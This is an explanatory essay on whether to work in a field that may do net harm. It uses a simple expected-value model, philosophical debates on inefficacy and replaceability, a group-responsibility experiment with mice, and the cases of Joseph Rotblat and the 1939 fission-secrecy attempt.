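# Deciding whether to contribute to a field that may be doing harm

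## What it means to fear that one's contribution does harm

Oliver Habryka leads the organisation that runs the online forum LessWrong. In September 2023 he wrote, in a published conversation with a colleague titled *Navigating an ecosystem that might or might not be bad for the world*, that he expected the community around his work to make the world a lot worse and did not know how to keep his own efforts from adding to the damage. That community works on the dangers of artificial intelligence, but the same problem can arise elsewhere. People who try to do good usually work within a field, meaning the people and organisations that work on one subject and draw on each other's output, together with their money and ideas. Good work tends to strengthen the field, so if the field does more harm than good overall, that work can make things worse. Chemists and physicists have faced this problem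 over weapons, and relief organisations have faced it in refugee camps.

Suppose the editor of a journal of pesticide chemistry suspects that pesticides do more harm by poisoning people than good by increasing harvests. Some of the good her journal does is a direct effect, which doesn't depend on the field's growth, as when a doctor reads an article in it and saves a poisoned farmhand. The journal also makes pesticide chemistry larger and more productive by helping chemists find each other's results and giving newcomers a place to publish. The good or harm that follows from this growth is the size effect. The editor can also refuse articles that leave out toxicity tests, which may change how chemists spend their time and money, and this change is the steering effect.

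In each case the relevant effect is the counterfactual one, the difference between what happens if she acts and what would have happened otherwise. The philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, describes this as comparing the actual history of the world with the history that would have followed from a different choice. He warns against dividing the total result equally among everyone who took part. Suppose five people together save 25 lives, and four of them could have done it without the fifth. Equal shares would credit the fifth person with five lives even though his presence saved nobody, and he could cite those five to excuse himself from saving someone else who will die without his help. By the same reasoning, a person who supplies one percent of a harmful field has not automatically caused one percent of its harm. She may have caused less or more, so she has to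 work out what her part changed.

She also has to do this before she knows how things will turn out. The standard tool is expected value, which she calculates by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. *The Cluelessness Objection*, a chapter on the website utilitarianism.net, calls the move from actual to expected value the natural response to ignorance about consequences. Full cluelessness, which means having no adequate basis for comparing the consequences of two acts, challenges that response. The editor's own problem is sign uncertainty, because she does not know whether the total effect of her work is good or bad. This is worse than not knowing how much good she does, because a charity that will save either ten lives or a thousand can carry on, but she cannot tell whether to work harder or stop.

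### A small model

The model below is an illustration made for this text, and its numbers describe no real field. Suppose a field has N units of resources, where a unit might be one full-time worker together with the money that supports them. Each unit produces value v, which is negative if the field does harm. A contribution adds n units, changes the value per unit by s, and has a direct effect d. Before the contribution the field produces Nv. Afterwards it produces (N + n)(v + s), and the direct effect comes on top. Subtracting the first amount from the second gives the total change:

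d + nv + (N + n)s

The term nv is the size effect and (N + n)s is the steering effect.

Suppose N is 1,000, n is 10, v is -1 and d is 0. The contribution enlarges a harmful field by 1%, and the size effect is -10. The steering effect is 1,010 times s, so the contribution breaks even only if s is 10/1,010, or about 0.0099. Someone who enlarges a harmful field by 1% therefore has to improve it by about 1% to offset the harm. When there is no direct effect, this percentage is the same however harmful the field is, because the required improvement is always n/(N + n) of the harm per unit.

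How hard it is to steer the field by 1% depends on the contributor. A firm that sells glassware to pesticide laboratories adds to the size of the field but has almost no say in what the chemists do with the glass. The editor might move the whole field by more than 1% while adding very little to its size. Steering can also go the wrong way. If a gifted chemist draws her colleagues towards more toxic compounds and s is -0.005, the total change falls from -10 to about -15.

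So far we have treated the field's harm as certain. Suppose instead that v is +1 with probability 0.6 and -2 with probability 0.4, and leave steering out. The expected value per unit is 0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2, so ten additional units have an expected size effect of -2. Enlarging the field is a bad bet even though the field is more likely to be good than bad, because the harm in the bad case is twice the benefit in the good one. But a direct effect of 3 would bring the expected total to +1, so a contributor can expect a field's growth to do harm and still have reason to work in it. The exchange between Habryka and his colleague, who writes under the name kave, was partly about these quantities. Habryka expected to add a good deal to the movement's "firepower" and doubted that his steering would have much effect, while kave answered that direct effects are often large.

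That +1 is fragile, though. It averages a gain of 13 if the field is good and a loss of 17 if it is bad. If the probability that the field is good drops from 0.60 to 0.56, the expected total becomes -0.2 and the advice reverses. Few people could defend the difference between 56% and 60% on a question like this one. Someone who could learn the sign of v before deciding, and contributed only if it was positive, would have an expected gain of 7.8 instead of 1, provided that the inquiry and the delay didn't reduce the gain.

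### The next unit and the average unit

The model gives the new units the same value as the old ones, but the values often differ, as they do in electricity. Holland, Kotchen and colleagues (2022), in *Why marginal CO2 emissions are not decreasing for US electricity*, estimated marginal emissions, the carbon dioxide that results from using a little more electricity, for different regions, hours and years. Average emissions in the American power sector fell by 28% between 2010 and 2019 while marginal emissions rose by 7%, according to an account of the research in Utility Dive, a trade publication. The two can move in opposite directions because additional demand draws on whichever plants can still raise their output, and over that decade these were increasingly coal plants. A householder who judged her own additional consumption by the falling average would have been wrong even about the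 direction of the trend.

In that case the next unit did worse than the average suggested, but in a harmful field it can also do better. The 1,000 units with an average value of -1 might consist of 500 that develop new pesticides at -3 each and 500 that study safe handling and antidotes at +1 each. Ten more units of antidote research would then add 10 to the total value, even though the field's average is negative. The original formula gives the same answer if s includes the change in the mix. The average rises from -1 to about -0.98, which makes the steering effect +20 and the size effect -10. Counting the new units at +1 and then adding the improved average as steering would count the same benefit twice.

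This is probably the most useful correction to the thought that one should not touch a harmful field. Its weak point is that resources do not always stay where a contributor puts them. A university that receives a grant for antidote research may move some of its own money to new pesticides. If 2.5 of the ten units shift like this, the bad half of the field does 7.5 more harm, which cancels the 7.5 gained by the good half. If all ten shift, the donor has in effect paid for ten units of pesticide development, which does 30 units of harm. General infrastructure has a similar problem. A journal or conference hall that serves everybody adds capacity wherever its users choose to employ it, so its value is likely to be nearer the average of the field than the value of the best work in it.

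### Why a small share is not zero

An easier response to this fear is to say that one's own part is too small to matter. Fields seldom respond smoothly to each additional worker or pound. A company may open a new laboratory only when it has enough staff to fill one, so most people who join the field before then will have changed nothing.

Kagan answers this line of thought, and his main example is buying a supermarket chicken. He assumes that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than the buyer enjoys the meal. The butcher orders chickens by the crate rather than one at a time, say 25 after every 25 sales. A customer who knows nothing about the day's sales then has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens. The expected harm is the suffering of one chicken (1/25 × 25 = 1), the same as if the butcher replaced each bird as it sold. The customer doesn't need to know the size of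 the crate, because a 1 in T chance of triggering an order for T chickens gives the same expected harm for any T.

Kagan then corrects a detail. If 67 people buy chickens on a given day, none of them makes a difference, not even the fiftieth, whose purchase prompts the second order. Had she walked past, the next customer would have prompted it. (This is an instance of replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same thing if one did not.) If exactly 75 people buy, every one of them makes a difference, because 74 sales would have led to one crate fewer. A purchase makes a difference only if the day's total is a multiple of 25, and a customer with no special information should put the chance of that at 1 in 25, so the expected harm is still one chicken. But Kagan allows that a buyer who knows for certain that there will be exactly 66 other purchases can buy a chicken without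 adding to any bird's suffering.

Kagan argues that even when a harm seems to grow too gradually for any threshold, some single step must make a felt difference. He imagines a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which raises the current by apparently too little for the victim to feel, so that nobody who flips a switch seems to make the pain worse. If the victim were asked at every setting whether he was in pain, he would answer no at zero and yes at a thousand, so some switch must change his answer. Julia Nefsky and other philosophers dispute this part of Kagan's case.

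The argument means that nv can be the right figure in the model even when harm increases in steps. Suppose the pesticide field's harm rises by 100 each time the field gains another 100 units. Ten new units have a 1 in 10 chance of completing the hundred, so the expected harm is 10, the same as before. Nine in ten such contributions will do no harm through growth, but contributors can't know beforehand whether theirs will be among them, so they have no reason to enter zero for that harm.

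Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, thinks that this reasoning leaves out what people do know. His counterexample is Richard, who prints paper T-shirts in his basement. Richard prints 20,000 at the start of each month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. By Kagan's method, a customer might estimate a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more shirts to be printed, for an expected effect of one shirt. But a customer who knows Richard's sales record can see that the chance of buying the 18,001st shirt is far smaller than 1 in 5,000, so the expected effect is close to zero. The probability of tipping a system over a threshold depends heavily on how far the system is from that threshold, so it can't be estimated from the size of the resulting jump in production alone.

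Budolfson believes that real supply chains are more like the basement than the butcher's counter. Shops and wholesalers always have some meat that goes out of date and ends up as dog food or animal feed, and this slack absorbs small changes in demand before they reach a farm. Ranchers decide how many cattle to raise largely by their land, their budget and the price of feed, so a tiny change in the price of beef hardly affects their decision. He also says that turning off the lights at home has essentially no expected effect on electricity generation.

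If he is right about a given field, its size effect is knv rather than nv, where k is the expected effect of an addition as a fraction of the average effect. By Kagan's argument k is about 1, while in Richard's basement it is near 0. If k is 0.1, the expected harm from adding ten units to the harmful field falls from 10 to 1, and the contributor needs to improve the field by only about 0.1% to offset it.

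*Counting Your Chickens*, by Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), is the fullest reply to Budolfson. They accept that he has refuted the general rule of 1 in T and that he is right about the T-shirts, but they deny that the market for chicken works that way. They cite an empirical estimate which implies that a million additional purchases in the United States lead farms to raise about 760,000 additional birds. That total is the sum of the effects of each successive purchase, so those effects cannot all be negligible. Someone who claims that her own purchase has a negligible effect must explain why it matters so much less than the others. A million purchases across the country in one week comes to fewer than three per supermarket, so it is hard to believe that hers belongs to some specially ineffective group.

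Their second argument grants that production may respond in jumps with wide gaps between them. Because nobody knows precisely where total consumption stands relative to the jumps, a buyer's chance of causing one is spread over the whole range. In an illustrative calculation, they put expected consumption at 9.6 billion birds, with a standard deviation of 10 million, and find an expected effect of at least 0.68 chickens per purchase. They advise against taking this figure literally. Their argument holds as long as the true figure is not hundreds of times smaller.

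They also argue that waste by itself shows nothing about how sensitive orders are to sales, a point that applies well beyond supermarkets. If one shop orders exactly what it expects to sell and another always orders a thousand chickens more, the second wastes a great deal, but both adjust their orders to sales by the same amount, so a purchase has the same expected effect in either. If signals get lost between the shop and the farm, the expected effect of a million purchases shrinks in the same proportion as the effect of one. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), argues similarly that if buffers defeat the case for one person changing her behaviour, they defeat the case for the group as well. Budolfson's claim about household lighting seems vulnerable to this argument, since power stations do burn more fuel when millions of homes use more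 electricity.

Isaacs and colleagues, then, seem to have the stronger argument about large, anonymous markets, but the dispute continues. A later paper, *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding*, concludes that attempts to show that individual vegans make a difference are unsuccessful or at best inconclusive. In *The inefficacy objection and new ethical veganism*, Schwarz (2025) proposes treating veganism as morally good but not necessarily a duty, partly because the replies to the objection may support this weaker view better than they support a duty.

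A person who contributes to a field may be one of a thousand, rather than one of many millions like someone buying a chicken, and she often knows a good deal about where the field has slack. If the field's funders already have more money than they can place, a further donor is in the same situation as with Richard's basement, and k for her donation may be close to zero. The same field may need only one more competent manager to open a second institute. For the manager who takes the post, k could be well above 1. At k = 5 the ten units become 50, and she would have to improve the field by about 5% to make up for it. Because k depends on which resource is scarce, a single value can't be used for the whole field.

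A contributor who believes that the field has enough slack to absorb her work without growing also cannot claim credit for its growth if the field turns out to be good. Her direct effect does not depend on the field's growth, so it matters relatively more when there is more slack. In the earlier example with the uncertain sign, setting k at 0.1 shrinks the expected size effect from -2 to -0.2, and a direct effect of 1 is then more than enough to justify the work.

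## Taking or leaving a weapons job that someone else would fill

Kagan's fiftieth customer made no difference by buying a chicken, because the next customer would have prompted the same order. Bernard Williams, a British moral philosopher, described a much more troubling case of this kind in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist who needs work, hears from an older colleague about a job developing chemical weapons. He is deeply opposed to such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will pursue the research with far greater zeal. George's refusal would therefore help to bring about more of the weapons he opposes.

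A utilitarian judges an act by the total wellbeing that results from it, and so will tell George to take the job. On this view, George is as responsible for what his rival does if he refuses as for what he would do in the laboratory. His opposition to the weapons counts only as a source of distress, weighed alongside the salary and all the other effects. Williams objects that this opposition is one of the commitments around which George has built his life. If George has to drop it whenever other people's plans change which act would produce the most wellbeing, he no longer acts from his own convictions. This is called the integrity objection, where integrity means acting on one's deepest commitments.

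Williams did not think integrity always outweighs consequences. In a companion case, a traveller, Jim, can save nineteen people by killing one who would otherwise die with them, and Williams thought Jim should probably do it. He complained that utilitarians reach this answer too easily and cannot explain why Jim should feel torn. So integrity gives George a strong reason to refuse, but Williams does not say how much worse the rival would have to be before George ought to accept.

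In *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, the philosopher Michael Cholbi gives a related reason for not judging a career by its results alone. He compares choosing a career to choosing whom to marry. Both choices shape who a person becomes, so he thinks it is unreasonable to demand that she always choose whatever is best for the world. But he considers some jobs wrong in themselves, such as developing deadlier microbes for warfare. He also defends a biochemist who turns down a valuable lobbying job, because several of her classmates could do it equally well. He doesn't discuss whether being replaceable could also excuse someone for taking the microbe job, which is the question George faces.

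The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the general excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In one example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. On the next raid, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but they all go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his share of the harm even if nobody can perceive it. This answers people who say that their share is too small to matter. It doesn't settle George's case, because a bandit who stays at home reduces the theft by a hundred beans, while George's rival will do the work if George turns it down.

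### Comparing oneself with a replacement

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) included the comparison with a replacement in a general method for choosing a career. Suppose a doctor employed by a charity saves ten lives a week. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she had turned hers down, someone slightly less able would have taken it and saved perhaps nine. She therefore makes a difference of one life a week. Someone who takes a highly paid job to give the money away is much harder to replace, because the next applicant would probably donate very little.

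MacAskill guesses that a typical graduate could do forty times as much good by earning and donating as by working for a charity. Her donations could pay for two charity workers and go to a charity ten times as cost-effective, and half the good she would do in the charity job would have happened without her (2 × 10 × 2 = 40). Most of the advantage comes from choosing where the money goes, and replaceability contributes only a factor of two.

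He then extends the argument to harmful jobs. In his example, an altruistic engineer considers working for a petrochemical company and donating much of her pay. If someone else would have done the job and caused the same emissions, nobody is worse off because she took it, and the people her donations help are better off. MacAskill adds that even those most exposed to climate change would ask her to take the job if they understood the situation. This is his main answer to the objection from harm. He likens the engineer to Jim.

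Some harmful jobs don't fit this pattern. A wheat speculator may do no more damage than her replacement, but she will make different trades and so hurt different people. Here MacAskill relies on the distinction between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it. If she does less harm than her replacement would have, she resembles someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. If she does as much harm or more, her donations must do far more good than her trading does harm, since few people would accept the foreseen deaths of 100 civilians to save 101 others. He also excludes what he calls reprehensible careers, such as working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard. He puts arms industry jobs in the milder category of "morally controversial" careers, which he thinks can sometimes be justified.

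MacAskill's historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to save about 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. George's usefulness also depends on being worse at the job than his rival. George would have to spend years as a half-hearted weapons chemist without losing the job or becoming interested in the work. MacAskill takes the danger of corruption seriously, but his remedies, such as publicly declaring one's intentions and signing a legal deed that commits one to give, suit a donor better than a saboteur.

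MacAskill grants for the sake of argument that Williams is right about George's integrity, but replies that many people are not in George's position. Some, especially young people still working out what they believe, have no deep commitment against the job. Others have a commitment that rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner may recoil from working for an oil company because people who do so usually harm the climate. But if she could reduce emissions by taking the job and donating her salary, her deeper commitment to protecting the climate would favour taking it. MacAskill cites Friedrich Engels, who hated his job in a capitalist firm but kept it to pay for Karl Marx's research and printing. Few people would say that Engels lacked integrity.

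Whether this second reply should persuade George depends on his commitments. If he wants the world to contain as few chemical weapons as possible, refusing the job is a mistake by his own standard. But if he is committed to never making such weapons himself, the fact that his rival is keener gives him no reason to change his mind. Many people who object to a field probably hold both commitments and have never had to separate them, because both are ordinarily reasons to stay away.

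### What happens to the other chemist

If George takes the post, his rival will look for work elsewhere and may displace someone else, who will then look for another job, and so on. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the iteration effect. He argues that a full analysis has to include every step in this chain, so comparing George with his rival is only the first step.

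The effect can be large. Suppose George would do 4 units of harm a year in the laboratory and his rival would do 10. George prevents 6 units by the simple comparison. But suppose the rival, if he loses this post, gets one at a second weapons laboratory and displaces a chemist who would have done 7 units of harm there. That chemist goes to work in a dye factory and does no harm. If George accepts, the two laboratories do 4 + 10 = 14 units of harm. If he refuses, they do 10 + 7 = 17. George therefore prevents only 3 units, half the original estimate.

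Now suppose the second laboratory had a vacancy it could not otherwise fill. If George refuses, his rival takes the first post, the vacancy stays open, and the total harm is 10. If George accepts, his rival fills the vacancy and the total is 14. Accepting adds 4 units of harm, exactly the amount George's own work does, even though he is far less zealous than the rival he kept out of the first laboratory. The result depends on whether the chain ends with someone leaving weapons work or with a laboratory filling a post that would otherwise have stayed empty.

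### How many jobs one more worker adds

Nobody can follow such a chain person by person, but economists can estimate its average result, which is how much total employment in a field rises when one more person becomes willing to work in it. This depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which employers increase hiring when wages fall by 1%, and the elasticity of supply is the percentage of workers who leave the field when wages fall by 1%.

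Take a field of 1,000 weapons chemists with a demand elasticity of 1 and a supply elasticity of 0.5. A 1% fall in wages would lead laboratories to hire 10 more chemists and lead 5 existing ones to leave. One additional willing chemist pushes wages down until the new jobs and the departures together make room for him. That takes a fall of one fifteenth of a percent, which creates 10/15 of a job and causes 5/15 of a departure. In general:

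additional jobs = demand elasticity / (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

With these figures the answer is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. George's refusal would remove about two thirds of a chemist from the field, and someone else would make up the remaining third. No laboratory would notice such a small change in wages, so the 0.67 is an average over many possible situations, like k in the earlier model.

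The formula changes the advice to George. If he joins, he adds his own work and displaces, on average, a third of another chemist. When the displaced chemists do an ordinary amount of harm, George reduces the total only if he does less than a third of that amount. If they do twice the ordinary amount, he has to do less than two thirds of the ordinary amount. Williams ruled out this complication by stipulating that there is one post and that the keener man will certainly fill it if George declines. MacAskill's claim that nobody is worse off when the engineer joins the oil company rests on a similar assumption. The claim fails if her joining allows the industry to employ two thirds of an engineer more. She may still do more good than harm, but her donations then have to make up for some damage.

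80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* compares how many jobs are added in different occupations when one more person takes a job. The number lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0.5 when the elasticities of labour supply and demand are equal. It is close to 0 where a regulator caps the number of places, as with training posts for barristers in Britain. In banking and consultancy it is probably below 0.5, because people there can easily move to other industries. In charity work it is above 0.5, because workers tend to strongly prefer that work and are less likely to leave when pay falls. For a highly specialised post that an employer struggles to fill, it may be close to 1.

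Some employers hire everyone who is good enough. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, describes the trading firm Jane Street this way and concludes that a person who takes a job there keeps nobody else out. A reader signing as Paul replied that such a firm still has to decide where to set the bar. He argued that firms will slowly raise it as more able people enter finance, so one more entrant has a smaller long-run effect than it seems from inside the firm. Todd, in the same discussion, put the usual effect at 0.2 to 0.8 of a job.

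It is hard to narrow that range for a particular occupation. 80,000 Hours cites one study that estimated the elasticity of nurse supply to individual hospitals at between 1.3 and 3.8, and a later one that estimated it at 0.1. If elasticities for a whole field were equally uncertain, a demand elasticity of 1 would give anything from 0.21 to 0.91 of an additional job. George would learn more by asking the laboratory what it will do if he says no. A government laboratory with a fixed number of posts and a queue of applicants is close to Williams's story, in which someone else would take the job, but that story doesn't fit a laboratory that has been advertising for a year.

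80,000 Hours had helped to spread the simpler version of the argument. Its early article *The replaceability effect* defended taking a job in a harmful industry, such as investment banking, in order to donate. The article mentioned the chain of displaced workers but treated the chain's effects as small because banking is highly competitive. It also dismissed the worry that taking such a job signals approval of the industry.

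In 2015, 80,000 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* played the idea down and described two ways in which people had misused it. Some ignored the harm they would do in a job because someone else would do it anyway, and others turned away from valuable work for the same reason. Replaceability shows only that a person's true effect is smaller than it appears, so someone in a very harmful job can still do great harm. Employers often cannot find a comparable second candidate, and a displaced candidate may go on to do useful work elsewhere. The article also gave reasons against harmful jobs that don't depend on the labour market, including damage to one's character and the encouragement it gives others. It added that shooting someone is still wrong even if a hit man is about to shoot him. 80,000 Hours apologised for oversimplifying the matter and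 for possibly discouraging people from taking jobs at effective organisations, including its own.

### When everyone has the same excuse

George believes what his colleague tells him about the rival. People who say "someone else would do it" are usually guessing, and they have an interest in believing it. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) tests how much this thought changes behaviour, and gives the example of Boris Johnson, who told Parliament in 2016 that if Britain stopped selling arms to Saudi Arabia, other Western countries with fewer scruples would take its place. His argument has the same form as the one put to George.

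In their main experiment, 124 people each chose between receiving nothing and receiving €10 for agreeing to the killing of a healthy young mouse. They had watched a video of mice dying in gas, and they knew that the consequences were real. Another 128 people faced the same choice in groups of eight. Each group had eight mice, and all eight would die if even one member chose the money. Everyone who chose it received €10, whatever the others did. (The laboratories that supplied the mice would otherwise have killed all of them, which participants learned only afterwards.)

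Of those who decided alone, 46.0% chose the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. A gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the setting had no effect. The researchers also asked group members how likely it was that the other seven had all refused, in which case their own decision would settle whether the mice lived. Half put the probability at 10% or lower, and members with lower estimates were more likely to take the money, as one would expect of people who weigh consequences. At a probability of 10%, giving up €10 makes sense only for someone who values the lives of the eight mice at more than €100.

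A second experiment replaced the mice with donations to a charity for children with cancer, and the effect was somewhat larger. Of those deciding alone, 39.7% kept €10 for themselves instead of giving €15 to the charity. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled the whole €120 donation, 58.3% kept the money. When the researchers repeated the exercise without warning, the share keeping the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points in the groups but barely changed among individuals. In a third version, group members decided in turn and could see what the others had done. In this version, 72.1% took the money, and once one person had taken it, almost everyone who decided later did the same.

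Every mouse in the group treatment died, but nearly all of them would have died even if nobody had behaved worse in a group, because one taker was enough. If eight people each have a 46% chance of taking the money, as they did when deciding alone, the chance that all eight refuse is 0.54 to the eighth power, or about 0.7%. A better measure of the group setting's effect is the increase in the share of people who took the money, which was 13 percentage points in the mouse experiment and 19 in the charity experiment. Most of those who took the money in groups would probably have taken it alone.

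The same arithmetic suggests that people who use the excuse are often right about the facts. In the charity experiment, every group that decided simultaneously contained at least two people who took the money, so no single participant could have saved the donation. Falk and colleagues found that participants overestimated their own influence. A job with many qualified applicants is similar, since only one of them needs to take it. But the excuse is true partly because other people are using it too. In the mouse experiment, the researchers estimate that participants valued the lives of eight mice at about €71 on average, yet every group gave them up for payments of €10 a person. That estimate depends on a statistical model, but eight people with that valuation would have done better, by their own values, to agree beforehand that nobody would take the money.

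The experiment cannot show whether someone who correctly believes he makes no difference is entitled to take the money. Andrew Fastow, who helped conceal losses at the energy company Enron as its finance chief, later said the company would have found another finance chief if he had refused. He added that this did not excuse him, and compared the excuse to justifying a murder by saying someone else would have committed it.

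### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish-born physicist who moved from British bomb research to the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build an atomic bomb. He worked on the weapon because he feared that Hitler might get one first, and he thought an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using his. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he wrote some forty years later, Rotblat recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, remarked that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat was shocked, since Soviet soldiers were dying in their thousands fighting Germany. He still carried on for several months because, as he explains in remarks quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he could not be sure that the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut.

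Towards the end of 1944, Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he asked to leave Los Alamos, the laboratory where the scientists designed the bomb. The intelligence chief there produced a thick file that accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with atomic secrets. Rotblat showed that the file contained invented conversations, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren's *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

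Several of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of the German threat. He gathered from conversations before and after he left that the most common reason for staying was scientific curiosity. Some wanted to see whether the bomb would work before debating its use, and others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A few agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. By his account, though, most scientists at Los Alamos had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

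Rotblat's departure seems to have changed almost nothing. The United States tested the bomb less than seven months later, and no colleague followed him out. He had little chance to influence others, because the intelligence chief insisted that he tell nobody why he was going. He and James Chadwick, the head of the British scientists, agreed that he would say he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. Judged only by whether it slowed the work or set an example, his refusal achieved very little in 1944.

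Unlike George, Rotblat had been willing to build the bomb for a particular purpose, and he left when that purpose disappeared. He was not an absolute pacifist, and in the essay he admits he might do the same again in a similar situation. A consequentialist could accept every step of this reasoning, because the work's original benefit had gone, its remaining uses looked harmful, and he had something better to do.

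That last consideration is missing from Williams's story, which gives George no attractive alternative. Rotblat went into medical physics because he wanted to decide for himself how people would apply his research, and he spent the rest of his academic career at a medical college and hospital. He also helped to found the Atomic Scientists Association in Britain and organised the Atom Train, a travelling exhibition about the good and bad uses of nuclear energy. Through this work he began collaborating with the philosopher Bertrand Russell, which led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 to discuss the nuclear danger. In 1995 Rotblat and the Pugwash organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize for working to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in international politics and eventually to abolish them.

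Rotblat might well have done all of this even if he had stayed at Los Alamos for another eight months. At Pugwash he met former colleagues from the Manhattan Project who shared his concern, so a physicist could stay until the end and still join the effort to control the bomb. Leaving early may have given him more authority as a critic, but his years of work on Pugwash probably mattered more than the work he withheld from Los Alamos.

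## Publishing the fission results of 1939 when any one laboratory could reveal them

More than five years before Rotblat left Los Alamos, a few physicists tried to keep Germany from learning that an atomic bomb might be possible. Keeping a secret achieves very little once a single colleague publishes it, whereas a scientist who refuses to work on a weapon may slow it a little even if his colleagues carry on.

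In Germany in December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons, the uncharged particles in atomic nuclei, can split uranium atoms and release energy. News of this process, called fission, was public by January. If each split also releases enough new neutrons, they can split further atoms in a chain reaction that spreads through the uranium. Nobody yet knew whether fission released enough neutrons for this to happen.

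Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi persecution, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), describes how Szilard proposed in 1935 that laboratories in a few countries share dangerous results privately. Szilard predicted that many people would think it too early to act until it was too late. In January 1939 he put the idea to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard wanted to assume that a chain reaction would work and take precautions.

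On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group studying fission in Paris. He explained that chain reactions might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and said he would send a cable if the Americans agreed on any restrictions. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work but did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French assumed that Szilard had given up. In mid-March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

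Fermi and Szilard's group had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi hated the idea but said he would accept the majority's wish, and asked the journal to delay printing. When he heard about the French paper, he thought there was no secret left. Szilard replied that the crucial figure, the number of neutrons released per fission, was still unpublished.

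At the end of March, Szilard and the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a definite plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists promised support, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also went along with the plan, although he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep it from military experts.

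Joliot replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work on neutrons. Szilard answered that this work concerned a harmless side effect. Joliot still decided to publish, and on 22 April *Nature* printed his group's estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility.

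### Why Joliot published

Joliot believed in open science, and he thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb. He also needed credit for discoveries to raise money for a reactor. Above all, he didn't expect everyone to keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting. The American government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes his refusal more narrowly to a letter in the *Physical Review* that had been sent in before all the Americans joined the agreement.

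Joliot's belief that others would publish anyway resembles what George's colleague told him about the rival chemist. But Weart finds that only one other group, at Columbia, was doing a similar experiment at the time, and it was holding back its papers. Joliot's decision therefore probably brought the news forward, though perhaps not by much, since Rotblat, who at first told nobody, also noticed the extra neutrons in 1939. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that once Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer knew about fission, they all thought of a chain reaction within about a week of each other.

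The April paper led George Thomson, a British physicist, to warn his government, and three German scientists wrote to theirs. A secret German meeting on fission followed on 29 April. Weart calls the failure of Szilard's plan disastrous. However, the paper also prompted British research, and according to Ord, British results helped persuade the American government to commit heavily to the bomb in 1942. The Germans never got a reactor to work. Someone who thinks it mattered greatly that the Allies stayed ahead of Hitler could reasonably doubt that Joliot's decision to publish did more harm than good.

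### The unilateralist's curse

Joliot had some selfish reasons to publish, but well-meaning people can produce the same result. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. The unilateralist's curse is that such a group will take harmful actions too often if each member relies on her own judgement, because one overly optimistic member is enough to cause them.

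In their model, an action has a true value V that nobody knows. Each agent sees V plus a random error and acts if the sum is positive. Suppose that V is -1, so the action is harmful, and that the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An agent will act wrongly only if her error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. If p is this probability and there are N agents with independent errors, the probability that at least one acts is:

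1 - (1 - p)^N

With five agents this comes to 58%, and with ten it is 82%, even though no agent has become less careful or less altruistic. As the group grows, its average estimate tends to get closer to the truth, but the highest estimate, which determines the outcome, tends to rise further above it. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins it and pays too much.

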